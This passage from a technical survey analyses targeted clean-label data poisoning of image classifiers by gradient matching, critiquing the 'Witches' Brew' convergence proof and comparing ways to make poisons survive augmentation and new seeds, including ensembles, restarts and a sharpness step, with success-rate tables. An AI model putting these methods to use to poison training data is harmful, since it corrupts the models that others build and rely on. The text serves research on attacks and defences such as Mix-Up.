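The proposition adapts a classical result by Zoutendijk on descent methods. It assumes that the adversarial loss has a lower bound and that its gradient is Lipschitz continuous, which means that the gradient changes by at most $L$ times the distance the weights move, for some fixed $L$. The victim trains by gradient descent, $\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k-\alpha_k g_k$. Let $a_k$ be the length of the adversarial gradient at step $k$, $t_k$ the length of the training gradient, and $c_k$ the cosine of the angle between them. As printed, the proposition has two parts:

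1. If $\alpha_k L<\beta\,c_k\,t_k/a_k$ for some fixed $\beta<1$, step $k$ lowers the adversarial loss.
2. If, in addition, $c_k$ stays above some fixed positive number from some step onwards, $a_k$ tends to zero.

The proof starts from the descent lemma, a standard bound on how far a function with a Lipschitz gradient can depart from its first-order approximation. For the victim's step it gives

$$\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_{k+1})\ \le\ \mathcal L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_k)-\alpha_k c_k a_k t_k+\tfrac{L}{2}\alpha_k^2 t_k^2 .$$

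The middle term is the gain from alignment, and the last term is the most that curvature can take back. The gain is larger when

$$\alpha_k L<2\,c_k\,\frac{a_k}{t_k}.$$

The derived ratio of lengths is the reverse of the printed one. The proof in the appendix to *Witches' Brew* also arrives at $a_k/t_k$, so the mistake is in the statement. (The appendix lacks the factor of 2 because it uses $L$ where $L/2$ would suffice.) The derived order makes sense because a longer training gradient increases the gain in proportion to its length but the possible overshoot in proportion to the square of its length, and so calls for smaller steps.

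The difference is easy to see with made-up values. Let the cosine be 0.02 and $L$ be 10, with $\beta$ close to 1.

| Largest step size allowed | Adversarial gradient 5, training gradient 2 | Adversarial gradient 2, training gradient 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Printed condition | 0.0008 | 0.005 |
| Condition in the appendix | 0.005 | 0.0008 |
| Condition with the factor of 2 | 0.01 | 0.0016 |

The printed condition is stricter than necessary for the first pair of lengths, but for the second pair it allows steps that harm the attack. Suppose the adversarial loss is $5\|\theta\|^2$, for which $L$ is exactly 10, and the victim takes a step of 0.004. Alignment lowers the loss by 0.0008 and curvature raises it by 0.002, so the loss goes up. The printed condition can fail this way whenever the training gradient is more than about 1.4 times as long as the adversarial gradient.

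Even the repaired condition is hard to meet. The ResNet-18 victims start with a learning rate of 0.1, ten times the limit of 0.01 in the table. With the same gradients, that rate would meet the condition only if $L$ were below 1. The limit also falls as the attack succeeds, because the adversarial gradient shrinks as the prediction for the target moves towards the adversarial label.

Geiping and colleagues evaluate their bound during a real poisoned run. They do not know $L$, so they set $\alpha_k L$ to 1, because they argue that ordinary gradient descent would not converge with a larger value. But that argument limits only the curvature of the training loss, and the $L$ in the proposition belongs to the adversarial loss. If $\alpha_k L$ were 1, a cosine of 0.02 would satisfy the bound only if the adversarial gradient were more than 25 times as long as the training gradient.

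### Smoothness

Standard deep networks do not satisfy the Lipschitz premise. Their ReLU units output the input when it is positive and zero otherwise, so the derivative jumps at zero. When a change in the weights switches a unit on for the target, the adversarial gradient can jump too, in which case it has no finite Lipschitz constant $L$.

Even without ReLUs, the gradient may have no global Lipschitz constant. *Gradient Descent in the Absence of Global Lipschitz Continuity of the Gradients* (Patel and Berahas, 2022) lists even linear networks of three or more layers among the models that lack one. For example, take a chain with one weight per layer, logit $w_1w_2w_3$ and a logistic loss. The second derivative of the loss in $w_1$ at $w_1=0$ is $(w_2w_3)^2/4$, which grows without limit as the other weights grow. The survey *Optimization for deep learning* (2019) reports no simple way to close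 this gap between the convergence theorems and practice, and notes that the constant may be exponentially large even where one exists.

For a smooth network whose weights stay in a bounded region, some constant exists. Patel and Berahas prove that, in that case, gradient descent with suitably shrinking steps approaches points of zero gradient. If the weights grow without bound, the gradient can stay away from zero and the loss can even diverge. Their theorem applies to the loss that the algorithm descends, which for the victim is the training loss, so it gives no direct guarantee about the adversarial loss.

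Still, the lack of smoothness is probably not the main weakness of the argument. The proposition uses $L$ only to ensure that the first-order estimate has the right sign, and researchers can check that estimate directly. In *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained a network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and compared the estimate with the actual change in loss on 100 test images at each training step. The correlation was 0.978. The network was small, with three hidden layers and 240,000 weights, and they used low learning rates and large batches to reduce noise. The estimate is likely to be rougher for a ResNet-18 with a learning rate of 0.1.

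### Mini-batches and clean images

The proposition assumes that each step uses the whole training set. *Witches' Brew* trains its victims on batches of 128 images. It also uses momentum, which carries part of each step into later ones, and weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero. With a budget of 1%, a batch contains 1.28 poisons on average, and about 28% of batches contain none. With the 0.1% budget typical for ImageNet, about 88% contain none.

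Averaged over the random choice of batch, the first-order gain is unchanged, because the expected batch gradient is the full gradient. The cost of curvature goes up, however. If $v$ is the mean squared distance between a batch gradient and the full gradient, the condition for an expected decrease becomes

$$\alpha L<\frac{2\,c\,a\,t}{t^2+v}.$$

In the first example from the table, a $v$ of 36 would cut the largest allowed step from 0.01 to 0.001.

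Clean images create a separate difficulty, because the proposition treats the attacker's cosine, which leaves them out, as the cosine for the full training gradient. For a budget $p$, the relevant inner product is

$$\langle g,g_{\text{adv}}\rangle=p\,\langle \bar g_{\text{poi}},g_{\text{adv}}\rangle+(1-p)\,\langle \bar g_{\text{clean}},g_{\text{adv}}\rangle ,$$

where the bars denote averages per image. Clean images of the target's true class tend to make the second term negative. If the budget is 1%, the average poison then has to push along the adversarial gradient more than 99 times as hard as the average clean image pushes against it. This is possible only because most clean images have little effect on the target, and those that do have an effect partly cancel out.

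Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Poisoning Fair Representations*, build both complications into a formula for the budget. Their attack uses gradient matching on tabular data to make a network's internal representation reveal people's sex or age, which the network is supposed to hide. For batches of $n$ images and gradient noise of size $\sigma$, they require

$$\frac PN\ \ge\ \kappa+\frac{\alpha L\sigma^2}{2n\,a^2}+\frac{\alpha L}{2},$$

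where $P/N$ is the budget and $\kappa$ is a small constant such as $10^{-4}$. According to this formula, noisier gradients and smaller batches make the attack harder, which agrees with the condition above.

However, the formula relies on too strong an assumption to explain the attack. Every poison's gradient must equal the adversarial gradient in both length and direction, apart from random errors that average out. This is a closer match than the attacker tries for. The formula also greatly overestimates how much poison is needed. With a learning rate of 0.1 and an $L$ of 10, the last term alone would require poisoning half the training set, whereas Geiping and colleagues succeeded on ImageNet by poisoning 0.05%. That term comes from calculating the penalty from curvature as if every image in the batch had the adversarial gradient. The result makes more sense as an amount of poison that would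 suffice under Liu and colleagues' assumptions than as the minimum they call it.

### The limit, and what it would mean for the target

According to the second part of the proposition, the adversarial gradient tends to zero. The proof uses the upper limit on the step size as though the victim always took steps of about that size. If the steps can be much smaller, the conclusion fails. For example, suppose there is one weight and both losses equal $\theta^2/2$, so the two gradients are identical. Step sizes of 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on, halving each time, meet every version of the condition. But the weight, and therefore the adversarial gradient, never falls below about 81% of its starting value.

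A weaker conclusion still holds if every step stays below a fixed fraction $\beta<1$ of the repaired limit. Step $k$ then lowers the adversarial loss by at least $(1-\beta)\,\alpha_k c_k a_k t_k$, and these amounts have a finite sum because the loss is bounded below. The weights move a distance $\alpha_k t_k$ in step $k$. So if the cosine stays above a fixed positive number, either the adversarial gradient tends to zero or the weights travel only a finite distance and settle at a point where it is not zero. The second could easily happen when the victim's training converges.

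The appendix has another error that affects how much to expect from a small cosine. It gives the cosine where the guaranteed decrease per step is proportional to the cosine squared. With invented values of 0.02 for the cosine, 5 for the length of the adversarial gradient and 10 for $L$, the best guaranteed decrease is $c^2a^2/(2L)=0.0005$ per step. Raising the probability of the adversarial label from 0.1% to 50% means lowering the loss from 6.9 to 0.7, which would take about 12,400 such steps, and a CIFAR-10 victim takes about 15,600 steps in 40 epochs. A barely positive alignment could therefore be enough if it lasted for most of the run.

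A real training run also becomes less able to move the target over time. The victims' learning rate drops tenfold at epochs 14, 24 and 35, so the first 14 of the 40 epochs account for about 93% of the sum of all the step sizes. The attack depends on how far the adversarial loss falls within those 40 epochs, which can't be determined from a statement about infinitely many steps.

Even if the adversarial gradient did vanish, the target might not have changed class, because the gradient can also be zero at a saddle point or on a plateau. For example, suppose a two-class model's logit for the target is $w_1w_2$. If both weights are zero, both derivatives are zero too, but the model gives each class a probability of 50%.

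For the networks in these experiments, a small enough adversarial gradient guarantees that the attack has succeeded. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, write the gradient of the loss as the output error multiplied by the derivative of the outputs with respect to the weights. With cross-entropy, the output error is the vector of predicted probabilities minus a vector with a 1 for the desired label and 0 elsewhere. A standard ResNet adds a bias to each output of its last layer, and the derivative of an output with respect to its own bias is 1, so the full gradient includes the output error itself. If the adversarial gradient has a norm below 0.5, the adversarial label must have a probability above 50%, so the network predicts it.

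The same fact puts the limit out of reach. A probability of exactly 1 requires infinitely large scores, so the adversarial gradient cannot tend to zero while the weights stay bounded, and weight decay usually keeps them bounded. The attack can still succeed without reaching the limit, because the adversarial label only has to score higher than the other labels.

### Alignment measured during training

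Geiping and colleagues call lasting alignment the strongest assumption in the proposition, because the attacker aligns the gradients at one set of weights, while the victim passes through thousands of others. To test this assumption, they trained one ResNet-18 on poisoned data and one on clean data, and measured the cosine between the adversarial gradient and the gradient of each mini-batch. In the first phase of training, the epoch averages were positive for both networks. The average then turned negative for the clean network, as expected for a network learning the target's true class, but stayed positive throughout training for the poisoned one.

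Early in training, the alignment is positive even without poisons, so the evidence for their effect is the later difference between the two networks. Geiping and colleagues stress the sign of the cosine more than its size because many batches contain one poison or none. But an average cosine above zero does not guarantee that the adversarial loss fell during that epoch, because the change in loss depends on the inner products, which give more weight to steps with long gradients.

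The measurement is also partly tied to the attack's success, because if the first-order estimate is accurate, the inner products must be positive on balance in any run where the adversarial loss falls a long way. The curves therefore support the claim that the attack works through many small aligned steps, but they do not explain why poisons made on the surrogate are aligned at the victim's weights. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) cites another paper by Geiping for the finding that alignment remains large during training, but that finding does not explain why the alignment persists either.

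### Why alignment might carry over to other weights

Smoothness alone would preserve the alignment only very close to the surrogate. Suppose that at the surrogate, the cosine between the adversarial gradient and the poisons' gradient is 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees. If the adversarial gradient has length 5 and $L$ is 10, moving the weights by 0.25 could turn it by 30 degrees and make it perpendicular to the poisons' gradient. Two networks trained from different random weights are much farther apart than that.

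Some of this distance is irrelevant to the attack. Renumbering a network's hidden units reorders its weights, but it reorders the entries of both gradients in the same way, so the cosine between them stays the same. Two networks with very different weights may therefore be similar for the attacker's purposes. Retraining does more than renumber units, so this is only a partial explanation.

Geiping and colleagues point out that the best unbounded poison is the target itself, so the gradients match at every set of weights. This does not imply that a bounded poison's partial match lasts as the weights change.

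Geiping and colleagues also cite *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018), which found a statistically significant correlation between how well evasion attacks on digit classifiers transferred and how well the gradients of the surrogate and the victim were aligned. Those gradients are taken with respect to the pixels of one image and compared across two models. The poisoner needs gradients with respect to the weights, computed on two sets of images, to match within one model and then to match again within another. The result is therefore a useful analogy, but it does not establish the premise. The similarity measure of Charpiat and colleagues, which Geiping and colleagues also cite, does compare two images within one network, but at one set of weights at a time.

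The clearest theoretical case for transfer comes from very wide networks. The inner product of two images' output gradients is called the neural tangent kernel. As the width goes to infinity, with suitably scaled weights, this kernel stops depending on the random initial weights and stays constant during training. *Few-shot Backdoor Attacks via Neural Tangent Kernels* (2022) explains that training such a network with a squared loss is equivalent to linear regression with this kernel. Output gradients that match on the surrogate would then also match on every victim with the same architecture, much as in the two-pixel logistic regression, where the alignment did not depend on the weights.

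The kernel changes during training in networks of ordinary width, and the same paper warns that poisons designed with a fixed kernel may not work on the real network. The cosine loss works better in wider ResNets, which fits this theory but is only weak evidence for it, since greater representational power could also explain the result.

### Adding up influence over a training run

Research on training-data influence provides a way to describe the whole run without assuming constant alignment. TracIn, the method of Garima and colleagues, asks how much each training example reduced the loss on a given test example. It adds up the first-order changes from all the steps that used the training example $z$:

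$$\text{TracIn}(z)=\sum_{k:\,z\in B_k}\frac{\alpha_k}{b}\,\big\langle \nabla_\theta\mathcal L(z,\theta_k),\ g_{\text{adv}}(\theta_k)\big\rangle .$$

Here $B_k$ is the batch at step $k$, $b$ is its size, and the test example is the target with the adversarial label. If training uses one example at a time and influence is measured by the actual change in loss instead of the first-order estimate, the training examples' influences sum exactly to the total fall in the adversarial loss. The attack therefore succeeds when the poisons' total influence outweighs the opposing influence of the clean images by a large enough margin. Alignment can fail at many steps as long as the sum over all steps is large enough, which is a much weaker requirement than the one in Proposition 1.

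Gradient matching in effect optimises one term of this sum, at the surrogate's weights, and ignores the lengths of the gradients. Garima and colleagues provide some evidence on how well a few terms can represent the rest. Their practical version uses only saved checkpoints, which may make the estimates less accurate, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes. On MNIST, one checkpoint from the middle of training agreed better with the full sum than the last checkpoint did, because gradients are small once the loss has flattened.

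Even in a fully trained surrogate, the adversarial gradient is still long, because a network trained on clean data usually has a high loss on the target with the adversarial label. A more serious concern for the attacker is that the most influential examples depend on the stage of training. When Garima and colleagues used TracIn to look for mislabelled CIFAR-10 images, it picked out more deer and frogs at the 30th checkpoint and more trucks at the 150th.

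The alignment loss ignores gradient length, and Hammoudeh and Lowd found a reason to do so. They trained 30 networks to tell frogs from airplanes using 10,000 images, and added 150 handwritten zeros labelled "airplane". The networks then classified all other handwritten zeros as airplanes, so the added images clearly determined the result. But TracIn and similar methods did not consistently rank them among the five most influential examples, because the networks fitted them so well that their gradients became tiny. Replacing the inner products in these methods with cosines, which ignore length, improved the ranking by up to 25 times on a standard measure. Clean-label poisons also tend to have short gradients, though Hammoudeh and Lowd did not test gradient matching.

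Their measurements also suggest that gradient matching may not work equally well on all layers. In networks with a backdoor, the first convolutional layer and the last linear layer contained 0.04% of the weights but accounted for more than half the length of the target's gradient. If the same is true of the networks in *Witches' Brew*, a high overall cosine similarity may mostly reflect a match in those two layers.

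*MAGIC* (2025) could test the account more strictly. It predicts almost exactly how a model's outputs change with its training data, so it could show how much of the change in the target's label comes from the poisons in a given run. Standard influence functions may not be accurate enough for this, since *Delta-Influence* (2024) reports that they fail to identify poisons accurately in deep networks when applied naively.

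The first-order argument thus explains how the victim's own optimiser can change one prediction through many small weight updates in a consistent direction. It does not predict how consistent those updates will be for a network with different initial weights. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that an attacker who does not know the seed can only make poisons that are influential on average over seeds, and a single surrogate covers only one seed. To find out whether the poisons work for other seeds, the attacker has to train new networks on the poisoned data.

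## Surviving the victim's data augmentation and random seed

The attacker does not know the victim's random seed, which determines the initial weights, the order of the images and the augmentations. The attacker may also not know the training recipe the victim chooses, which includes the number of epochs and the optimiser.

The order in which the victim sees the images should matter least. The victim uses each poison once per epoch in any order, so the poisons' combined effect on the target is about the same, to a first-order approximation. The initial weights could matter a great deal, because the attacker has matched the gradients only at the surrogate's weights. Augmentation changes the poison images themselves.

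In Geiping and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, the victim adds a black border four pixels wide to each image, cuts out a random square of the original size and flips the result half the time. The square can sit in 81 positions, so with flips each image has 162 versions, only one of which is the image as the attacker left it. Over 40 epochs, the victim has about a 22% chance of training on a given poison in that exact form at least once.

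Geiping and colleagues test each set of CIFAR-10 poisons on eight victims with different seeds, but each set of ImageNet poisons on only one. With only one victim, it is impossible to tell whether a failure was due to an unlucky seed or a difficult target.

### Augmenting the poisons while making them

The attacker cannot predict which augmentations the victim will draw, but can make poisons that work on average over many of them by augmenting the poisons at random before every update. If $T_i$ is the random transformation of poison $i$, the attacker is in effect minimising

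$$\mathbb E_{T_1,\dots,T_P}\left[\,1-\cos\Big(g_{\text{adv}},\ \sum_{i=1}^{P}\nabla_\theta\mathcal L\big(F(T_i(x_i+\Delta_i),\theta),y_i\big)\Big)\right],$$

where $\mathbb E$ is the average over the transformations. Each update uses one random draw, and 250 updates with fresh draws approximate the average. The target needs no such treatment, because the victim does not augment images at test time.

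The attacker has to convert the result into a change to the original pixels, so the transformation must have a derivative. After a shift or crop, the pixels of the new image generally fall between those of the old one. Bilinear interpolation fills each new pixel with a weighted average of the four nearest old ones. If the new pixel lies a fraction $a$ of the way between two columns and $b$ of the way between two rows, its value is

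$$(1-a)(1-b)\,z_{00}+a(1-b)\,z_{10}+(1-a)b\,z_{01}+ab\,z_{11},$$

where the $z$ are the four old values. The derivative with respect to each old pixel is just its weight. The attacker multiplies the derivative of the alignment loss at the new pixel by these weights and adds the results to the derivatives of the four old pixels. Pixels that the crop removes get nothing in that update.

This procedure favours patterns that survive the transformation. Suppose a perturbation adds 16 to one pixel and subtracts 16 from its neighbour. A half-pixel shift averages the two changes to zero, whereas it would preserve a perturbation that adds 16 to both pixels. An attacker who ignores augmentation has no reason to prefer the second perturbation.

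Geiping and colleagues tested the technique on a ResNet-18 with a budget of 1% and a bound of 16.

| Surrogates | Attacker augments | Victim augments | Poison success | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | 100% | 0 |
| 1 | no | yes | 32.5% | 12.27 |
| 8 | no | no (as printed) | 78.75% | 11.77 |
| 1 | yes | yes | 91.25% | 6.14 |

The first row is the best evidence that poisons carry over to new seeds. Its victims trained without augmentation, but they started from new weights and saw the images in a new order, and all 80 gave the target the adversarial label. Poisons crafted on a single surrogate therefore worked despite changes in the initial weights and data order, at least for these ten targets and this fairly loose bound. Two thirds of the attacks failed when only the victims used augmentation. Having the attacker use it too raised the success rate to 91.25% without additional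 passes through the network.

Poisons made without augmentation tend to fail for nearly all seeds or for few of them, depending on the target. The evidence is the standard error in the second row, which is 12 points. It would be about 5 if all ten sets of poisons had the same chance of success and results varied only because of random differences between victims, and about 15 if each set always worked or never did.

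As printed, the victims in the row with eight surrogates do not augment their data, so that row should be compared with the 100% in the first row, and the ensemble seems to have weakened the attack. But according to the caption, differentiable augmentation can replace an ensemble of eight models, which the table supports only if the victims in that row did augment. The ensemble would then have raised the success rate from 32.5% to 78.75%, and the remaining gap to 91.25% would be smaller than its standard error of about 13 points.

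The PDF and HTML versions of the paper by Geiping and colleagues have the same mark, so a file conversion error is unlikely. The mark is probably wrong, but until someone repeats the experiment, the 78.75% is weak evidence for the value of ensembles.

### Restarts and ensembles

Restarts guard against a bad starting point for the perturbations, but they give no new information about the victim's seed because the attacker scores every set of poisons on the same surrogate.

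Using an ensemble of surrogate models helps a poison work on a victim trained from a new seed, as it did in MetaPoison. A pattern that matches the target's gradient on surrogates from eight different seeds is more likely to match it on a model trained from a ninth.

The two techniques differ mainly in how much computation the attacker has to do beforehand. On CIFAR-10, training one surrogate for as long as the victims takes 40 epochs, and optimising the poison with eight restarts takes about 20 more, ignoring the extra backward pass. With eight surrogates and eight restarts, training takes 320 epochs and optimisation about 160, eight times as much in total.

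Adding restarts or surrogates brings only a modest gain when the perturbations are large. *Analysis of Data Security Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning* (2022), a dissertation by Fowl, one of the developers of gradient matching, plots success against computing time for one or eight restarts combined with one, two, four or eight surrogates. The scale for success runs only from 86% to 100%, so even one restart on one surrogate did nearly as well as the standard attack, and the versions that used more computing time had at most 14 points to gain. Geiping and colleagues found that more restarts helped by themselves, and that a larger ensemble benefited from more restarts.

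None of these combinations makes the poisoning easier for the victim to notice. In the same setting, validation accuracy was 92.1% to 92.3% for clean networks and 92.0% to 92.2% for poisoned ones, however many surrogates and restarts the attacker used.

A smaller perturbation bound leaves more room for improvement. On a public benchmark of 100 fixed attacks on CIFAR-10 with a bound of 8, gradient matching succeeded against a ResNet-18 45% of the time with one surrogate and 55% with four. If the two sets of results were independent, the difference would have a standard error of about 7 points, so the benchmark gives only moderate support for a gain. The additional surrogates were also ResNet-18s, and they barely changed the success rate against victims with other architectures.

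Geiping and colleagues recommend restarts and small ensembles in their conference slides, but for ImageNet they used a single downloaded network as the surrogate. Restarts were still feasible there, but an ensemble of different seeds would have required the whole training set and several complete training runs on it.

### Poisoning the worst nearby model

An ensemble samples a few of the networks that the victim might obtain. He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack*, try instead to prepare for the least favourable one. They consider all the weights that fit the poisoned training set well, with a training loss below some threshold $\tau$, and aim to lower the adversarial loss at the worst of them:

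$$\min_{\Delta\in\mathcal C}\ \max_{\theta}\ \mathcal L_{\text{adv}}(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathcal L_{\text{train}}(\theta,\Delta)\le\tau .$$

If the attacker could make this maximum small, every network that fitted the data would misclassify the target, whatever its seed.

A clean-label attack probably cannot achieve the aim as literally stated. The poisons carry correct labels, so a network trained on clean data may already fit most of them. If that network's training loss is below $\tau$, it belongs to the set even though it classifies the target correctly. The attack can still succeed because the victim's optimiser follows the gradients of the poisoned images, rather than picking the network that fits the data but is worst for the attacker.

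He and colleagues do not search the whole set. They take one trained network with weights $\theta^*$ and look only at weights within a distance $\rho$ of it:

$$\min_{\Delta\in\mathcal C}\ \max_{\|v\|\le\rho}\ \mathcal L_{\text{adv}}(\theta^*+v)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta^*\in\arg\min_\theta \mathcal L_{\text{train}}(\theta,\Delta).$$

The inner maximum comes from research on the sharpness of a loss, which is the largest increase in the loss from a small change to the weights. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method, looks for weights around which the training loss is flat, since such networks tend to do better on new images. The attack by He and colleagues applies the idea to the adversarial loss, so that a small change to the victim's weights will not undo the attack.

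Finding the maximum exactly would be another difficult optimisation, so they take a single step of length $\rho$ along the adversarial gradient:

$$\hat v=\rho\,\frac{g_{\text{adv}}(\theta^*)}{\|g_{\text{adv}}(\theta^*)\|}.$$

The attacker computes the target's gradient again at $\theta^*+\hat v$ and uses it in the alignment loss in place of the original:

$$1-\cos\big(g_{\text{adv}}(\theta^*+\hat v),\ g_{\text{poi}}(\Delta,\theta^*)\big).$$

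The attacker still computes the poisons' gradient at the unperturbed weights. Since the surrogate does not change, the attacker computes the new gradient once, before the first update. This adds only one gradient computation, for a single image.

A further approximation shows what the step does. If $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the adversarial loss at $\theta^*$, then for a small $\rho$

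$$g_{\text{adv}}(\theta^*+\hat v)\ \approx\ g_{\text{adv}}+\rho\,\frac{H g_{\text{adv}}}{\|g_{\text{adv}}\|}\ =\ \nabla_\theta\big(\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}+\rho\,\|g_{\text{adv}}\|\big).$$

The attacker matches the gradient of the adversarial loss plus a penalty on that loss's steepness, so training on the poisons should both lower the loss and flatten it.

In the two-pixel logistic regression, the step has no effect on the poisons. With $\rho=0.05$, it moves the weights from $(2,-1)$ to $(2,-1.05)$ and the adversarial gradient from $(0,-0.731)$ to $(0,-0.741)$. The gradient is slightly longer but has the same direction, and the cosine doesn't depend on length. In a model with two layers, the step can also change the gradient's direction. Suppose the logit for the target is $w_1w_2$ and the weights are $(1,-0.5)$. A step of 0.05 then turns the adversarial gradient by about 1.5 degrees, and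 a step of 0.5 turns it by about 11. Any benefit of the method must come from this kind of turning, which also makes a match on one network unreliable on another.

In the objective, $\theta^*$ is a network trained on the poisoned data, at which the attack may already have worked, but in the gradient-matching version it is the usual surrogate trained on clean data. The step therefore starts from a network that classifies the target correctly and moves to one that does so more confidently. A radius of 0.05 is also tiny compared with the distance between networks trained from two different seeds. The worst-case victim motivates the method, but only experiments can show whether it helps with new seeds.

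### Tests with and without the sharpness step

He and colleagues made their poisons on a ResNet-18 and trained new ResNet-18 victims from random weights for 160 epochs. Each success rate is an average over 50 trials, each with ten random pairs of target and adversarial class. Besides CIFAR-10, they used CIFAR-100, which has the same number of training images but 100 classes, and SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. In each table cell, the first figure is for plain gradient matching and the second is for gradient matching with the sharpness step.

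| Dataset and budget | ε = 16 | ε = 8 | ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1% | 72.9% → 80.1% | 35.4% → 48.4% | 10.3% → 16.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.2% | 63.4% → 70.8% | 26.8% → 31.5% | 6.4% → 11.2% |
| CIFAR-100, 1% | 90.2% → 91.6% | 62.1% → 86.8% | 11.3% → 31.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 0.2% | 53.6% → 74.9% | 33.4% → 52.6% | 7.4% → 12.1% |
| SVHN, 1% | 62.6% → 71.2% | 44.2% → 55.7% | 31.3% → 42.1% |
| SVHN, 0.2% | 37.4% → 48.5% | 25.7% → 38.2% | 17.4% → 23.3% |

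The sharpness step helped in all 18 comparisons, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the overall improvement. The individual figures for the two CIFAR datasets have standard errors of about 1 to 4 points. On CIFAR-10, the gain of 7 points at a bound of 16 is only about 1.5 times its standard error, but the gain of 13 points at a bound of 8 is about 3 times its standard error.

The largest gains are on CIFAR-100, where the step added at least 20 points in three of the six settings. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, so if He and colleagues took their poisons from the adversarial class, as is usual, a 1% budget covered every training image of that class. This may be why plain gradient matching already reached 90% at a bound of 16.

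The perturbation bound still matters more than the sharpness step. On CIFAR-10 with a 1% poison budget, reducing the bound from 16 to 8 halved the success rate of plain gradient matching, and adding the sharpness step recovered about a third of that drop. At a bound of 4, five out of six attacks failed even with the step.

He and colleagues used a radius of 0.05 throughout, which is the default in SAM. They varied it on CIFAR-10 with a 1% budget and a bound of 16:

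| Radius ρ | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison success | 76.5% | 80.4% | 82.1% | 77.5% | 69.3% |

As the radius approaches zero, the method becomes plain gradient matching, which succeeded about 73% of the time. A radius of 0.5 did slightly worse. At that distance, the one-step approximation is poorer, and the target's gradient may point in too different a direction from the gradient at the surrogate's weights. The best radius was 0.1, so tuning the radius might improve the main results a little.

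He and colleagues also plot the adversarial loss, which is smoother with the sharpness step than without it. This fits the intended mechanism, but the plots cover only one dataset and one attack setting.

The sharpness step can be combined with ensembles and restarts, and He and colleagues measured attack success and running time for several such combinations. In one passage they describe the ensemble as made up of different architectures, so their results may not isolate the effect of averaging over seeds.

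| Surrogates | Restarts | Poison success | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 80.0% | 157 |
| 2 | 1 | 83.5% | 319 |
| 4 | 1 | 86.3% | 748 |
| 8 | 1 | 87.1% | 1,563 |
| 1 | 2 | 81.7% | 297 |
| 1 | 4 | 83.5% | 719 |
| 1 | 8 | 86.2% | 1,380 |

Using eight surrogates or eight restarts raises attack success by six or seven points but takes about nine or ten times as long. The sharpness step improves plain gradient matching by about as much with almost no extra computation, so an attacker has good reason to use it first. The times probably leave out surrogate training, because eight surrogates take hardly longer than eight restarts. With training included, restarts would take much less time than surrogates for nearly the same success.

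### Longer training

Geiping and colleagues reached 90% or slightly more on CIFAR-10 with plain gradient matching, but He and colleagues reached only 72.9% with the same method, architecture, budget and bound. They attribute the gap to training length, since the original victims trained for 40 epochs and theirs for 160. If this is right, an attacker cannot count on 90% against victims who train for longer.

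The 160-epoch victims kept the initial learning rate of 0.1 for 80 epochs, compared with 14 for the 40-epoch victims, and the sum of their step sizes over the whole run was about 5.6 times as large. If the poisons pushed the target equally effectively at every step, this extra training would help the attacker. For it to hurt the attack, the poisons' influence must fade relative to that of the clean images. One possible reason is that the network fits the poisons so well that their gradients become very small, while images of the target's true class continue to push the target the other way.

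The appendix by He and colleagues directly compares training for 40 and 160 epochs, at bounds of 16 and 8. Success was lower with the longer training, with and without the sharpness step. They call the decrease slight, which is hard to reconcile with a gap of more than 17 points.

Restarts may explain some of the difference. Geiping and colleagues used eight. He and colleagues seem to have used only one in their main experiments, because their main result with the sharpness step, 80.1%, is almost identical to their 80.0% for one surrogate and one restart. Adding seven more restarts raised the success rate to 86.2%. But in Fowl's plot, the 40-epoch attack did only a few points worse with a single restart, so restarts are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

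Experiments with several targets show the opposite pattern. With four targets, a budget of 1% and a bound of 16, Geiping et al. reported an average success of 36.25% per target for plain gradient matching, while He et al. reported 62.9%. If long training were the main difference between the experiments, it should have lowered He et al.'s figure here too. The two groups' implementations or choices of targets must therefore also differ, which makes the comparison between their papers a poor measure of the effect of training length. The direct comparison in the appendix is better evidence, and it supports only a small effect.

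Training length may also affect the comparison with older attacks. For a bound of 16 and a budget of 1%, He and colleagues list success rates of 42.5% for MetaPoison, 3.7% for the bullseye objective and 1.3% for feature collision. Apart from rounding, these are the figures that Geiping and colleagues obtained with 40-epoch victims, so they may not come from 160-epoch victims. This problem does not affect the comparison between gradient matching with and without the sharpness step.

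He et al. also trained victims for 500 epochs and with a cyclical learning rate, but only for backdoor and availability attacks. They left out targeted attacks because a single victim either misclassifies the target or does not, so there is no gradual curve to plot. How well targeted poisons work in such long runs is therefore still unknown.

### Other optimisers and unfamiliar augmentations

The attacker's derivation assumes gradient descent, but the victim may use another optimiser or an augmentation that the attacker did not simulate. He et al. tested several such variations on CIFAR-10, again with a 1% budget and a bound of 16.

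| Victim's training | Gradient matching | With the sharpness step |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 73.1% | 80.1% |
| Adam | 80.2% | 85.4% |
| Cut-Out | 82.4% | 90.3% |
| SAM | 74.3% | 80.7% |

None of the changes protected the victims. Adam rescales the gradient separately for every weight, so its steps do not point along the gradient that the attacker matched. Even so, the success rate was about seven percentage points higher with Adam than with SGD. The poisons evidently work without exact alignment, as one would expect from an attack that relies on the sum of many small steps.

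SAM also changes the gradient. At each step, the victim computes it at the nearby weights where the training loss is highest. This hardly changed the success rate, even though SAM tends to find flat minima, where poisons made on one surrogate might have stopped working.

The most surprising result is that Cut-Out raised the attack's success rate by nine or ten points, even though it blanks out a random square in each training image, which should destroy part of the perturbation. A shift or flip moves every pixel of a perturbation relative to the network's grid, whereas Cut-Out leaves the remaining pixels in place. This might explain why Cut-Out does little damage, but not why it helps the attack. The finding by Geiping and colleagues that shifts and flips defeat an unprepared attacker therefore does not extend to every augmentation.

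Of the methods that He and colleagues tested, only Mix-Up, which blends pairs of training images and their labels, was an effective defense. In *Vision Transformers Under Data Poisoning Attacks*, Peery (2023) also found Mix-Up and the related Cutmix effective when fine-tuning a different kind of network.

### Poisons that the victim never collects

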